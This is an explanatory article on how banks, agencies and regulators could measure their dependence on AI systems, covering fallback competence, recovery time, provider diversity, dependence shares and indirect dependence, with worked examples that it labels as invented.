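# Measuring dependence on AI systems: ceilings, fallback competence, recovery time and provider diversity

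## Why anyone would measure dependence on AI

A service depends on artificial intelligence (AI) when it would fall below an acceptable level if its AI systems were unavailable for a stated period, such as a day or a month. Banks, hospitals and ministries use AI in more and more of their work, but some could do the same work without it, only more slowly, so use alone does not show dependence. Measuring dependence means finding out which services would fall below an acceptable level, how far they would fall and how long they would take to recover. There is no standard way to do this, and the closest methods come from continuity planning and bank supervision.

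### A bank loses its payment monitor

Banks have to monitor payments for fraud and money laundering. Many have used a rules engine, a program that compares each payment with a list of written conditions (a large sum, a new payee, a country on a watch list) and sends any matches to a human analyst. Suppose a bank replaces its rules engine with an AI model that has learned from past payments which ones to flag. The model catches more fraud and bothers fewer honest customers. After a year the bank no longer wants to pay for two systems, so it switches off the rules engine, stops updating the rules and moves most of the analysts to other work. *The AI Resilience Gap* (Shelby, 2026) uses a replacement like this to illustrate an exposure that the usual checks on AI models would miss.

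The bank could suddenly lose the model. The supplier may have an outage or stop offering it, or the bank may withdraw it after finding that it let stolen money through. The bank can then either let payments through unexamined or hold them. Both options are harmful, and the amount of harm depends on four quantities.

The more of the bank's work depends on AI, the bigger the problem. Payment monitoring depends on the model, but no customer would notice if the AI assistant that tidies up staff emails were gone. To separate these two kinds of use, the bank needs a minimum service level, the lowest volume and quality at which it still counts a service as functioning. For payments, that might mean clearing a stated share the same day and missing no more than a stated amount of fraud.

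A fallback is how a service continues when it loses its AI component. Here, the bank's fallback is a few remaining analysts and an emergency rule that someone writes that morning. Fallback competence is how well the people who would take over perform the task without AI, and the bank can know it only by testing them. It differs from fallback capacity, which is the amount of acceptable work they can deliver in a given time with the tools at hand. Capacity can be low even when the analysts are excellent, because there are only a few of them.

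Recovery time runs from the loss or failure of the AI until the service is back at a stated level. The bank might get the same model back, buy another or rebuild the old rules, and each option takes a different amount of time.

Provider diversity is the degree to which the bank can turn to suppliers that do not fail together. An AI provider is a company that supplies a model or a product that uses one. Many products are built on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that one developer trains at great expense and other companies adapt. The bank may therefore have contracts with two monitoring vendors and discover that morning that both use the same foundation model. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one event disables several supposedly separate systems.

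Some invented figures show how the quantities combine. Let the emergency rule hold 4,000 payments a day for review, and let the ten remaining analysts clear 60 each, or 600 in all. The bank then falls behind by 3,400 payments a day, and its backlog is

(payments needing review per day − fallback capacity per day) × recovery time in days.

If the supplier needs nine days to restore the model, the backlog reaches 30,600. If the bank had kept forty analysts practised in the work, the backlog would be 14,400. With only ten analysts but a second provider that takes over after one day, it would be 3,400. The last figure holds only if the event doesn't also disable the second provider, and all three assume that the analysts decide well, which a test of their competence would have to establish. The extent of dependence matters again because a bank that loses several services to the same failure cannot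 move staff from one to cover another.

The loss can also be hard to notice. Shelby treats silent degradation, in which the system keeps answering on time but its answers get worse, as the most important way AI fails. When launderers change their habits or the provider updates the model, the monitor's scores can become less accurate. Outage alarms don't go off, because it still scores every payment within a fraction of a second. By the time an analyst spots the problem, the bank may have been without a working monitor for weeks.

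### The two questions regulators ask

Regulators ask whether people can safely rely on a model like this one and, separately, whether the service survives when the model fails.

The European Union's AI Act concerns the first question. It sorts AI systems by the risk they pose to people and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. Under the rules reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, a high-risk system must reach appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain them throughout its life, and its instructions must state how accurate it is. The EU has postponed the main high-risk requirements, which will apply from December 2027 to systems that the Act lists by their use and from August 2028 to AI inside regulated products.

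Two other instruments call for much the same thing but are not legally binding. The International Organization for Standardization, or ISO (2023), publishes ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for how organisations manage AI. An organisation that follows it sets policies and objectives for responsible use, carries them out, checks the results and corrects problems. The standard does not cover the details of particular applications. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) offers a voluntary framework that lists the characteristics of a trustworthy system, including validity, safety, security, explainability and fairness.

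The question about survival has its fullest answer in British financial regulation. The Bank of England's *Operational resilience* (2021), issued jointly with the Prudential Regulation Authority and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), assumes that disruptions will occur and shifts attention from individual systems to the services customers receive. A firm first names its important business services, those whose disruption could do intolerable harm to clients or endanger the firm or the financial system. Payroll is not one, because no outside customer receives it, but the firm must still take it into account where an important service needs it.

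The firm then sets an impact tolerance for each important service before anything goes wrong. The FCA defines this as "the maximum tolerable level of disruption to an important business service", meaning the most that the firm or its regulator will accept. It must include a length of time or a deadline, such as the end of the day, and where appropriate other measures, such as the number of interrupted transactions. The firm also documents the people, processes, technology, facilities and information behind the service. Under the FCA's *Building operational resilience* (2021), firms had until March 2025 to be able to stay within their tolerances, and they must show that they can do so in severe but plausible scenarios.

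The European Union has a parallel law for its financial firms, the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA). Firms must identify every process that depends on an outside technology supplier, estimate what a severe disruption would do to them and test their continuity plans at least once a year. All but the smallest must keep spare technical capacity. A strategy for spreading work over several vendors is optional. Shelby points out that both regimes cover AI. Under DORA, a model that supports a financial service is information technology like any other, and under the British rules it is a resource that the firm has to map.

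### How a system passes one test and fails the other

In the week before it lost its model, the bank could have met the AI Act's high-risk standard, with measured accuracy, full documentation and an analyst who could overrule any decision, and held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. An examiner who asked whether the bank could rely on the model would then have found little to object to. But if the examiner had also asked what would happen to payments if the model disappeared the next day, the answer would have been that the bank needed nine days to recover. If its impact tolerance was two days (again an invented figure), the bank would have failed that test.

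The bank in this example probably does more than the AI Act would require. The law firm William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* describes draft guidelines that the European Commission published in May 2026, under which systems for detecting fraud or money laundering are not ordinarily high-risk. A system for detecting money laundering would become high-risk if it were also used to judge customers' creditworthiness. So a model that a whole payment service depends on may be subject to few of the Act's requirements, because the Act ranks systems by the harm they may do to people's safety and rights, not by how heavily a service depends on them.

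The two questions are most easily confused when it comes to human oversight. The AI Act requires oversight for high-risk systems, and a bank may be tempted to list the same arrangement in its continuity plan. Shelby objects that oversight helps a service continue only if the manual fallback is staffed, the staff can still work without the AI, and they use the fallback often enough to keep it usable. Otherwise, Shelby calls the fallback "fictional". The payment analysts, for example, have spent a year approving or rejecting cases that the model picked out, and have stopped practising the separate task of finding suspicious payments in an unsorted stream.

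A system can also be unfit for its job in a service that could run without it. A bank that has kept a fully staffed call centre, for example, can immediately switch off a customer-service chatbot that gives unreliable answers.

The documents divide less cleanly than Shelby's comparison suggests. NIST's voluntary *AI RMF Core* (2023) recommends contingency processes for failures in other companies' AI that an organisation considers high-risk, and it recommends considering workable non-AI alternatives. Article 15 of the AI Act says only that backup and fail-safe plans "may" be among the means of making a system robust. Neither requires an organisation to find out how long its service could run without the AI, so the bank's case would still not be covered.

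Shelby's further claim, that many firms leave AI out of their resilience work, has less support. It rests mainly on a division of labour in which model risk specialists handle trustworthiness, operations staff handle continuity, and the two rarely keep a common register. That is a plausible reason to expect the omission, but it does not show how many firms have made it.

A weakness of the resilience rules is that a tolerance measured only in hours of outage is not breached when a service runs all day but gives wrong results. Shelby proposes that firms also set in advance how inaccurate a model may become before they treat it as failed. The British rules allow for this, since they already provide for measures other than time.

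### Where the idea comes from

Continuity planning is the oldest source of interest in measuring dependence. Organisations planned for fires, floods and power cuts long before they used AI, and this planning gave them the habit of asking what each function needs and how soon it must be restored. DORA requires financial firms to answer both questions, the first through a business impact analysis and the second through recovery time objectives.

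Financial supervisors added a public reason to measure dependence to the private ones firms already had. The British authorities opened the discussion in 2018, consulted on rules in 2019 and settled them in 2021. The rules require a firm to weigh harm to its customers and to the financial system as well as its own losses. Supervisors can also see when many firms depend on the same supplier, which no single firm can see. In 2025 the EU's financial regulators named 19 technology companies as critical to the sector, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. *AI companies will likely come under EU financial supervision, regulators say*, a December 2026 CNA report, notes that the list included no company devoted purely to AI, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, though officials expected one to be added.

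The remaining reason to measure dependence is a worry about people more than about services. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humans could gradually lose their influence over economies and states as institutions stop needing human work. On a smaller scale, the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) observes that people stay competent to oversee AI through practice, and that AI now does the work that gave them that practice. *Proving human fallback before AI runs the system*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the worry testable by asking whether an institution could run for 72 hours without AI, under stress, this week.

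These traditions do not always have the same goals. A bank that can switch from one AI provider to another within an hour does well by the standards of continuity planning, but being able to switch does not keep its analysts in practice at working without AI. Anyone reporting a figure for dependence therefore has to state whether it assumes the loss of one provider or of all AI.

### What a ceiling would be

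A dependency ceiling is a maximum level of measured dependence set by an institution or regulator. The ceiling is a proposal, and the term is not established in law or science. Shelby sorts AI dependencies by whether another provider, a reduced or non-AI path, or nothing could take over, but does not use the term. An impact tolerance instead limits how much disruption a service may suffer. A firm can hand any amount of work to AI and still meet it, provided the service is restored in time.

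A ceiling on dependence would need a lower trigger level, so that action starts early enough to take effect. For example, a bank with ten important services might decide to let no more than three of them depend on AI. If retraining staff takes a year and the bank doesn't start until the third service depends on AI, a fourth may depend on it before the first analyst is ready. The bank might therefore start retraining when the second service becomes dependent.

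## What it means to depend on AI

A service depends on AI if its output would fall below a minimum level at some point while the AI was withdrawn. Suppose a bank wants no more than three of its services to depend on AI. It can't tell which ones do by watching an ordinary working day. For each service, it has to specify the minimum level, how long the withdrawal lasts, and what else the bank loses at the same time, then work out whether output would fall below that level.

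### How the answer changes

In this invented example, a city office decides applications for housing support. An AI system reads each application and drafts a decision, and with its help the staff complete 1,000 a day. Without it they could complete 600 a day for ten working days, by working overtime and putting off other tasks, and 450 a day after that. The office requires at least 500 acceptable decisions a day. It would stay above that minimum if it lost the AI for a week, so it does not depend on the AI for a loss of that length. Changing any one of the four conditions could reverse the answer.

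| Condition | Daily output without the AI | Daily minimum | Dependent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decisions, one week, only this AI system lost | 600 | 500 | No |
| Different service: same-day emergency payments, which the AI picks out of the pile | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| Higher minimum service level | 600 | 700 | Yes |
| Longer withdrawal: one month | 450 from day 11 | 500 | Yes |
| Wider withdrawal: the office also loses its AI translation tool | 400 | 500 | Yes |

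In symbols, let q(t) be the number of acceptable decisions on day t after the loss, m the daily minimum and T the number of days the loss lasts. The service depends on AI if

the lowest value of q(t) from day 1 to day T is less than m.

Hasty decisions that fail the office's quality standard do not count towards q(t). If losing AI for a day would take the service below its minimum, losing it for a month would too, because the month includes that day. The office can therefore report the shortest loss that would take the service below its minimum, here eleven working days, which is more useful than reporting only whether the service depends on AI.

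British bank supervisors already ask firms for much of this. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Impact tolerances* says a firm can state that it will not tolerate a service running below a certain percentage of normal capacity for a specified period. The firm also has to consider what happens if related services that share the same resources fail too. The tolerance must hold at peak times, so a housing office following this rule would have to check that it copes in January as well as in June. The firm must set the tolerance without considering the cause or likelihood of the disruption. That also suits a test of dependence, since the chance that an AI system will fail is separate from what happens if it does.

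The housing office could hide its dependence by lowering its minimum to 400, so it needs a reason for the number it chooses. The FCA's glossary entry for *impact tolerance* sets the limit at the point where further disruption could cause intolerable harm to clients or endanger the financial system. An office that pays housing support could similarly set its minimum at the output below which applicants start to lose their homes.

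Labour law offers a precedent for considering the length and scope of a disruption. According to an International Labour Organization digest of decisions on strikes, an ordinary service can become essential when a strike lasts long enough or spreads widely enough to endanger people's lives, safety or health.

### Use, benefit and overreliance

In everyday speech, dependence often means heavy use. The young adults interviewed for *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) associated dependence on chatbots with chronic use, efficiency and delegation. They also mentioned fading abilities and distress when the chatbot was unavailable, and only these last two concern what would happen without it. Someone who consults a chatbot forty times a day may still manage well when it is down.

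Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, came closer to the counterfactual. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025, and one of their scales runs from a user who functions normally without AI to one who cannot function without it. An AI model assigned the levels from single conversations, so the scale records how dependent people appear while using the chatbot, not what they did after losing it. When the researchers compared the model's ratings on their various scales with human ratings, over 95% were within one level. But there are only four levels, and one level can separate a user who feels uncomfortable without AI from one who has difficulty functioning.

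Figures on institutions have a similar weakness. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that watches for risks to the financial system, reviewed ways to monitor AI in finance. It found that publicly available indicators mostly track adoption, which may not match the vulnerabilities supervisors worry about. To judge how critical an AI service is, a supervisor has to understand how it fits into a firm's operations, and the FSB doubts that surveys alone can show this.

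An organisation can also benefit greatly from an AI system without depending on it. The housing office's AI adds 400 decisions a day, yet the office could lose it for a week and still do well enough. Dependence can also come with a small benefit. Suppose an AI system raises the share of ambulance calls that dispatchers prioritise correctly from 96% to 98%, and the service's minimum is 97% (invented figures again). The service depends on the system for those two percentage points because it would miss its minimum without them.

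Overreliance means trusting an AI system beyond its ability. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) defines it as accepting a wrong output or delegating something one should not have delegated. A programmer who accepts AI-written code with a security hole is overrelying on the system. The paper uses "overdependence" for a lasting pattern in which people substitute AI for their own judgment and learning, and adds that overreliance and overdependence can each arise without the other.

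Experiments on overreliance usually give people AI advice, some of it wrong, and record what they do with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) describes two ways of scoring the results. The traditional method counts all wrong advice that people follow as overreliance and all correct advice that they ignore as underreliance. But a person who agrees with the AI may have reached the same answer alone. A newer method therefore also considers the person's own judgment, measuring how often people rightly reject wrong advice and how often they replace a wrong first answer with the AI's correct one. Those first answers are some evidence of how well people decide without AI, but not of how much work they could do in a day without it.

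Suppose staff at a housing office see 100 AI recommendations, 20 of them wrong, and accept 15 of the wrong ones. They overrely on the AI and need to check its recommendations better, but the office may still be able to do without it for a week. A hospital pharmacy could have the opposite problem if its staff catch every bad suggestion but could not check enough prescriptions by hand if the system were down. It would need more staff or a second system.

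An alternative is to define dependence by control. *A Framework for Institutional AI Resilience*, an independent researcher's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, grades institutions by who can change their AI system without their consent and who can revoke their access to it. An institution that owns its model, data and hardware has "Genuine Control", and one that uses a model through a supplier's service has "Dependent Control". These grades help to show how an institution might lose its AI system, but not what would happen if it did. A hospital with its own model could still lose it to a flood or withdraw it after finding a serious fault. A charity that uses a supplier's model to polish its newsletter has little need of the model, even though it has no control over it.

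### Sorting dependencies by criticality and substitutability

Once an institution knows which services depend on AI, it has to decide which to work on first. Shelby proposes a Criticality-Substitutability Matrix for this. Criticality, rated high or low, is how much an AI component contributes to an important business service, and so how badly its failure would hurt that service. Substitutability, divided into three classes, is how easily the institution could continue the service without that component.

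A dependency is substitutable if the firm could adopt another model or provider within acceptable effort and time. It is degradable if the service could fall back, within its impact tolerance, to a reduced path or one without AI, such as manual work or a rules engine. It is irreducible if no workable fallback exists. Combining these classes with the two levels of criticality gives four tiers.

| Tier | Criticality | Class | Treatment |
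|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | High | Irreducible | Get assurance from the provider, plan an exit, inform the board and work to make the component replaceable |
| 2 | High | Degradable or substitutable | Set a tolerance for running without the AI and rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Low | Irreducible | Contain it and watch for its spread into critical services |
| 4 | Low | Substitutable | Apply standard monitoring and change control |

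The tiers do not cover components that are degradable and of low criticality. These presumably belong in Tier 4, since the firm has an alternative and little at stake.

Shelby applies the matrix to three invented cases from a British financial firm. In one, an AI assistant answers customers' first questions, and a staffed contact centre could take over all of this work. The assistant is highly critical but degradable, so it falls in Tier 2. If the firm shrinks the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1 even though the AI has not changed.

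Another case is the payment monitor whose owner has scrapped the old rules engine. The owner has no other way to do the work without AI, so the monitor is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. Maintaining a set of rules could make it degradable.

The remaining case is a provider of one of the most capable general-purpose models. The firm uses this model for its customer-service assistant, several internal productivity tools and the analysis of new customers' documents. It would lose all of these together if it lost the provider, so Shelby assesses the provider as a whole.

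The matrix is less helpful for judging the scope of a loss, because Tier 2 covers both substitutable and degradable dependencies. Suppose a bank can switch its payment monitoring between two AI providers but has no rules engine and too few analysts to fall back on. The monitoring would survive the loss of either provider, but not an event that disabled both or a discovery that made the bank stop using such models. The contact centre would survive all of these, but both services are in Tier 2. A firm could avoid this confusion by classifying each dependency twice, once for the loss of its provider and once for the loss of all AI.

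Shelby acknowledges that the classes are qualitative and suggests replacing them with a score for the effort and time a substitution would take. Without one, two assessors who disagree about what counts as "acceptable effort and time" can put the same component in different classes.

Financial firms in the European Union already report similar ratings for IT services they buy from outside. For services that support critical or important functions, they rate how replaceable the provider is (four grades), how hard it would be to bring the service in-house (three grades), and the impact of discontinuing it (low, medium or high). A supervisor could use these ratings as a starting point for AI, but could not tell from them whether a firm could work without AI, since bringing an AI service in-house may mean running a similar model on the firm's own computers.

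### Hard cases

Many accountants could not finish a day's work without a pocket calculator. They can replace one that breaks, so they depend on having some device that calculates rather than on a particular calculator, and hardly anyone minds this dependence. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that losing speed at mental arithmetic may matter little because calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and mistakes usually do little harm. Sharma and colleagues similarly judge that a person who loses the ability to steer by the stars but gains GPS is not disempowered. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that large language models, the systems behind chatbots, are different from calculators because they are less reliable and may weaken broad abilities such as critical reasoning.

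These are good reasons to worry less about calculators and GPS, but people still depend on them. A crew that cannot find its ship's position without GPS depends on GPS, however rarely it fails. If reliability ruled out dependence, nobody would count as dependent on a reliable AI system until its first long outage.

A claim about dependence has to specify how long the loss lasts and what is lost, as the example of electricity shows. A hospital with generators and three days' fuel can do without the grid for a day but not for a week. A power cut may also disable the hospital's AI, its other computers and its lifts. If the hospital then fails, that is little evidence of its dependence on AI, because it might have failed in the same way before it had any. To assess its dependence on AI separately, the hospital has to consider losing AI while the power stays on.

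Some tasks have only ever been done by AI. For example, a system might read every ward patient's vital signs each second and warn nurses when someone is getting worse. No nurse ever worked that way, so no skill has been lost. Whether the ward needs the system depends on the minimum service level. If the minimum is the old standard of a check every few hours, the ward can meet it without AI. But the hospital may since have moved sicker patients onto the ward because the monitor was there. The old checks would no longer keep them safe, so the minimum would have to include constant monitoring. The ward would then depend on AI, but a test of lost skills would miss this because its nurses are as skilled as ever. A replacement may also be hard to build. The FSB observes that financial firms often have to choose between a ready-made generative model and no generative AI at all, because developing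 their own would take too much money and talent.

In the next case, the staff can do the work but are not allowed to. Suppose the law requires an AI system to check every scan at a clinic, and the clinic's radiologists could read the scans safely without it. If the system goes down, the clinic has to close or break the law. The clinic depends on AI under the definition because its lawful output falls to zero. More training would not help, but an emergency exemption agreed in advance would. The exemption should not be automatic, since the rule may exist for a good reason, and the PRA recognises that suspending a service sometimes does less harm than continuing it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes the reverse, where an organisation keeps the legal authority to switch off an AI system but has no workable alternative. A fallback has to be both possible and permitted, so an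 assessor should check each separately.

Competitors can also affect whether a firm depends on AI. Suppose twenty insurers each need to settle 600 claims a day, and each could settle 400 with its own staff if it lost its AI. Each plans to hire 20 temporary workers, who can each settle 10 claims a day, but the local agencies have only 200 of these workers. (These figures are invented too.) One insurer on its own would reach exactly 600. If all twenty lost their AI together, they would want 400 workers and get an average of 10 each, enough to settle an average of 500 claims a day. Each insurer could honestly report that it does not depend on AI, but it would be right only about a loss that affected it alone. Someone who can see all twenty plans, such as a supervisor, would have to add up the planned hires to find the shortfall.

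### When no single decision depends on AI

An institution as a whole can depend on AI even though no single decision may appear to when examined alone. An experienced official can make almost any one decision by hand in an afternoon, but the institution has to make thousands a day, and the same people are the fallback for many of them.

Shelby's shared provider shows how this happens inside one firm. Suppose, using invented figures, that covering for the customer-service assistant takes 25 extra staff, the productivity tools 10 and the document analysis 20. The firm has 30 people it can move to any of the three. It could cover the loss of any one tool, so an assessor who checked the tools one at a time would find no dependence. But if the provider failed, the firm would lose all three at once and need 55 people. In general, a firm with R reserve staff can cover each loss separately if every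 requirement r₁, r₂, … is at most R, but it can cover them all at once only if r₁ + r₂ + … is at most R.

With 30 people, the firm could cover for both the productivity tools and the document analysis but leave customers waiting on the phone, or it could staff the phones but stop taking new customers. Because the managers choose which service falls below its minimum, the dependence is a property of the firm rather than of any one service, and people can identify it only by considering the losses together.

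Counting by provider would reveal some of these cases. The FSB suggests one such indicator, the number of critical AI services that rely on a single provider or on closely connected ones. But Shelby concedes that none of the uses in this example may be critical on its own, in which case the indicator would be zero. To catch the problem, the firm would have to list everything that runs on the provider's model, including minor tools, and add up the staff it would need if they all stopped at once.

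## Counting the decisions and institutions that could not function without AI

A firm that has listed everything running on one provider's model can extend the list to all its AI and calculate how much of its work it could not do without AI. Its dependence share is the total weight of the decisions its staff could not make to standard at a stated time after losing AI, divided by the total weight of all its decisions. To calculate it, the firm lists its services and the decisions in each, marks those that involve AI, works out which of them would fail without it, and gives every decision a weight. Small choices in this process can change the result greatly, as in the example below, where one choice moves it from 4% to 75%.

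### A worked example

A hypothetical benefits agency makes 1,000 decisions a day, and AI takes part in 600 of them. Four hours after losing all its AI, the agency could not make 200 of the decisions to the required standard. After four days, its staff would have found the old forms and called in experienced colleagues, and the number it could not make to that standard would fall to 60. The agency's use of AI is therefore 60%, and its dependence share is 20% after four hours and 6% after four days.

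| Type of decision | Per day | AI takes part | Not possible after 4 hours | Not possible after 4 days | Money per decision | People affected per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit renewals | 500 | 350 | 40 | 0 | £360 | 2 |
| Emergency payments | 100 | 80 | 80 | 0 | £200 | 3 |
| Fraud checks on large arrears | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 | £10,000 | 1 |
| Appointments | 340 | 110 | 20 | 0 | £0 | 1 |
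| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 200 | 60 | | |

In symbols, let dᵢ(t) be 1 if the staff could not make decision i to standard at time t after the loss, and 0 if they could. Let wᵢ be the weight of the decision. Then

dependence share at time t = Σ wᵢdᵢ(t) ÷ Σ wᵢ.

If every decision has a weight of 1, this gives 200 ÷ 1,000 and 60 ÷ 1,000.

The share falls between the two times, even though a service that depends on AI for a day also depends on it for a month. The share describes a single moment, while a service counts as dependent if it falls below its minimum at any point during the loss. Suppose the agency's minimum for each service is 90% of its normal decisions. After four hours, emergency payments and fraud checks are both below that level. On day four, only the fraud checks are. A four-day loss still takes both services below their minimum, because people who needed money on the first day didn't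 get it. If the agency published only the 6%, readers wouldn't see that emergency payments had failed. The agency should choose its times from the deadlines of its services, so that four hours covers emergency money and four days covers renewals.

### What counts as one decision

The share of decisions that depend on AI varies with what counts as a decision. To renew a benefit, an official may check the claimant's identity, income, household and eligibility. If staff need AI only to check income, they still can't finish any renewals without it, so the dependence share is 100% if the agency counts renewals but 25% if it counts checks. The choice of unit matters even more for automated systems. A bank's fraud model may score a million payments a day, and if each score counts as a decision, the bank's few hundred decisions on loans and complaints will hardly affect the total.

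Financial firms already have trouble counting their uses of AI. The *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) for June record one member's concern that firms define an AI use case inconsistently. The consortium is a forum with industry that the Bank of England and the FCA set up in 2025. Another part of the discussion suggests a possible reason for the inconsistency, which is that most uses of generative AI combine several connected models and components, so one firm may report a single use where another reports five.

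An institution can avoid much of this by counting only results that someone outside it receives, such as a payment, a refusal or an appointment. The British resilience rules define important business services in a similar way. Counting results also prevents a firm from lowering its share of AI-dependent decisions by splitting its easy tasks into smaller ones. It does not make institutions comparable, because a hospital discharge and a parking permit would each count as one decision.

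### AI inside purchased software

The agency knows about the systems it bought as AI, but it may not know that the supplier of its case-management software has added a model that sorts incoming applications. If the agency records that no AI is used on those applications, it will not test what happens to them when the model is unavailable.

The news site FIN reports that outside suppliers provided 17% of the AI use cases in the Bank of England and FCA's 2022 survey of British financial firms, and about a third in 2024. Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that in the 2026 survey they provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms rated as highly material (highly important to the firm). A supplier's system was therefore about 1.8 times as likely to get that rating as any other system.

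These figures include only the AI that firms knew about and reported, and firms classify it differently. The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that when firms modify a supplier's model, some still call it a third-party model and others call it their own. A firm could therefore appear to depend less on suppliers just by relabeling its models.

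A contract may not help much either. In February 2026, members of the AI Consortium discussed how little firms can see of the design of suppliers' models, and how suppliers often change them at short notice. Legal 500 reports that 81% of the firms in the 2026 survey relied on supplier assurances and contract terms for highly material external systems. A supplier that promises to disclose its AI may still use components from other companies that have made no such promise.

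An institution that can't yet find all its AI can report a range. Suppose the benefits agency can't tell whether AI takes part in 50 of the 400 decisions it marked as free of AI. AI then takes part in between 60% and 65% of its decisions. If staff could make none of those 50 without the software's hidden model, the dependence share after four hours could be as high as 25%, so the agency should report 20% to 25%.

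### Who judges what would fail

The quickest way to apply the counterfactual test is to ask managers how important each AI system is. In a 2024 survey of British financial firms, described by the law firm Lewis Silkin (2024), firms rated 62% of their AI use cases as low in materiality and 16% as high. The 16% differs from a dependence share for British finance in two ways.

A highly material system may have a good fallback, as Shelby's customer-service assistant does. A bank may also give a low materiality rating to a small tool that reads scanned documents, even though nobody can open a new account without it.

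The 16% also differs in its denominator, which counts only AI use cases and leaves out all work that involves no AI. If the benefits agency calculated its figure that way, it would divide 200 by the 600 decisions that use AI and report 33% instead of 20%.

In the British government's latest survey of businesses, 32% used AI and 14% considered AI tools to be of high or critical importance to their operations, according to ABC Money's *BCC says wider AI adoption could lift UK GDP more than 10%* (2026). The article's wording suggests that the 14% is a share of all businesses, which would mean that almost half of those using AI consider it that important. If it is instead a share of only those using AI, fewer than 5% of all businesses do. Anyone using the figure should check which businesses were asked the question.

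Firms may also have a reason to give low ratings. At its June meeting, the AI Consortium heard that banks often classify generative AI as high-risk under model risk management rules, and that this can make it hard to keep controls proportionate. A manager who expects a high rating to bring more paperwork has some incentive to avoid one. There is no direct evidence here that managers act on this incentive, but it is a good reason not to let the people who run a system rate it.

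A more reliable method is to take the AI away from a sample of cases and record which ones the staff can finish to standard. The test has to cover the loss of every system at once, because several services may share the same reserve staff. Testing each system separately might find only 120 decisions that the staff could not make, when testing them all together would find 200.

### Choosing the weights

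The benefits agency gets very different results if it weights its decisions by money or by the number of people affected.

| Weight | Dependence share after 4 hours | Dependence share after 4 days |
|---|---|---|
| Every decision counts equally | 20% | 6% |
| Money | 79% | 75% |
| People affected | 24% | 4% |

The fraud checks explain most of the difference. Each day they make up only 6% of decisions and affect 60 of the 1,700 people concerned, but they control £600,000 of the £800,000 that the agency handles.

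The right weighting depends on its purpose. A finance ministry that fears losses from fraud has reason to weight decisions by the money involved, while a minister who wants to know how many households would notice a failure would weight them by the number of people affected. Neither weighting accounts for the urgency of some payments, such as £200 for a family with no food. The agency could weight decisions by the harm a delay would cause, but someone would have to judge how many late renewals are as bad as one late emergency payment.

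An agency should fix its weights before it sees the results, as firms do with impact tolerances, so that it can't pick the weights that give the most flattering figure. It should also publish the underlying counts so that others can apply their own weights.

An authority faces the same choice when it combines figures from many institutions. Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that ten of the 196 responding firms had 43% of all the AI systems and 62% of the highly material ones. A system at one of these ten firms was a little more than twice as likely to be rated highly material as one elsewhere. The ten would have about a twentieth of the weight in an average that counts each firm equally. The Financial Stability Board similarly notes that large numbers of small firms in public statistics can obscure how much the biggest institutions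 use AI.

### Why the share can rise with time

The agency's share fell from 20% to 6% because its staff worked out how to make more kinds of decision without AI. By day four they know how to make 940 of the 1,000 daily decisions. But working by hand is slower, and if their fallback capacity is 840 a day, another 100 decisions join the backlog every day.

The number of decisions that fail depends on how the agency manages its queue. To keep the arithmetic simple, this example gives every decision a five-day deadline. The agency could give up on 100 decisions a day and make the other 840 on time. With the 60 that the staff can't make at all, 160 decisions a day would fail, a dependence share of 16%.

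If it instead takes cases in order of arrival, no case is late at first, but the wait gets longer each day. After 42 days the backlog reaches 4,200, which is five days' work. From then on every new case is late, and the dependence share is 100%. An assessor who stopped the test in the first week would have recorded only 6%.

The share can also rise later for reasons other than queues. Staff who cover the gap with overtime get tired, temporary workers leave, and some records become too old to use. A risk score that the AI calculated last week may still be usable today but not in three months. An institution can check for a later rise by calculating the share at several times, including at least one after it expects its backlog to reach the deadline.

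### Institutions that depend on AI through others

An institution that uses no AI can still depend on it through other institutions. In a hypothetical city with ten public institutions, two, the payments office and the identity registry, would fall below their minimum service levels if they lost their AI. Five others could lose their own AI without much trouble, but each needs one of those two to function. The hospital, for instance, can't pay its suppliers without the payments office. The remaining three could manage without AI or either of those two institutions. Direct dependence is 20%, and including indirect dependence brings the total to 70%.

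A questionnaire sent to each institution would miss this. The hospital's managers could correctly answer that they don't need AI to treat patients, and they may not know how the payments office does its work. Someone has to collect a list of essential suppliers from each of the ten institutions and trace the links between them.

The rule for doing so is simple. Mark every institution that depends on AI directly. Then mark any institution that can't do without one that is already marked, and repeat until there are no more to add. In symbols, let aᵢ be 1 if institution i depends on AI directly, and let eᵢⱼ be 1 if i cannot do without j. Then

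xᵢ = 1 if aᵢ = 1, or if eᵢⱼ = 1 and xⱼ = 1 for at least one j.

Institution i is dependent, directly or indirectly, if xᵢ is 1. In the city, the first round adds five institutions and the second adds none.

This borrows from input-output analysis, a method that the economist Wassily Leontief developed to trace how industries supply one another. It starts with a table, A, that records how much of each industry's product every other industry needs to produce £1 of output. Multiplying the table by itself gives A², the amounts needed through one intermediate industry. A³ gives the amounts needed through two, and so on. The total needed, directly and indirectly, is

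A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. The sum settles at a finite value as long as industries use less than they produce.

How much an industry spends on something is a poor guide to whether it can do without it. In another invented example, shops spend 2p of every £1 of sales on payment services, and the payments company spends 10p of every £1 it earns on AI. Each £1 of shop sales therefore pays for 0.02 × 0.10 = £0.002 of AI, or a fifth of a penny. But if the shops can't take cards without the payments company, and the company can't run without AI, the shops would lose most of their sales when the AI failed. The same shops may spend far more on advertising and be able to do without it for months.

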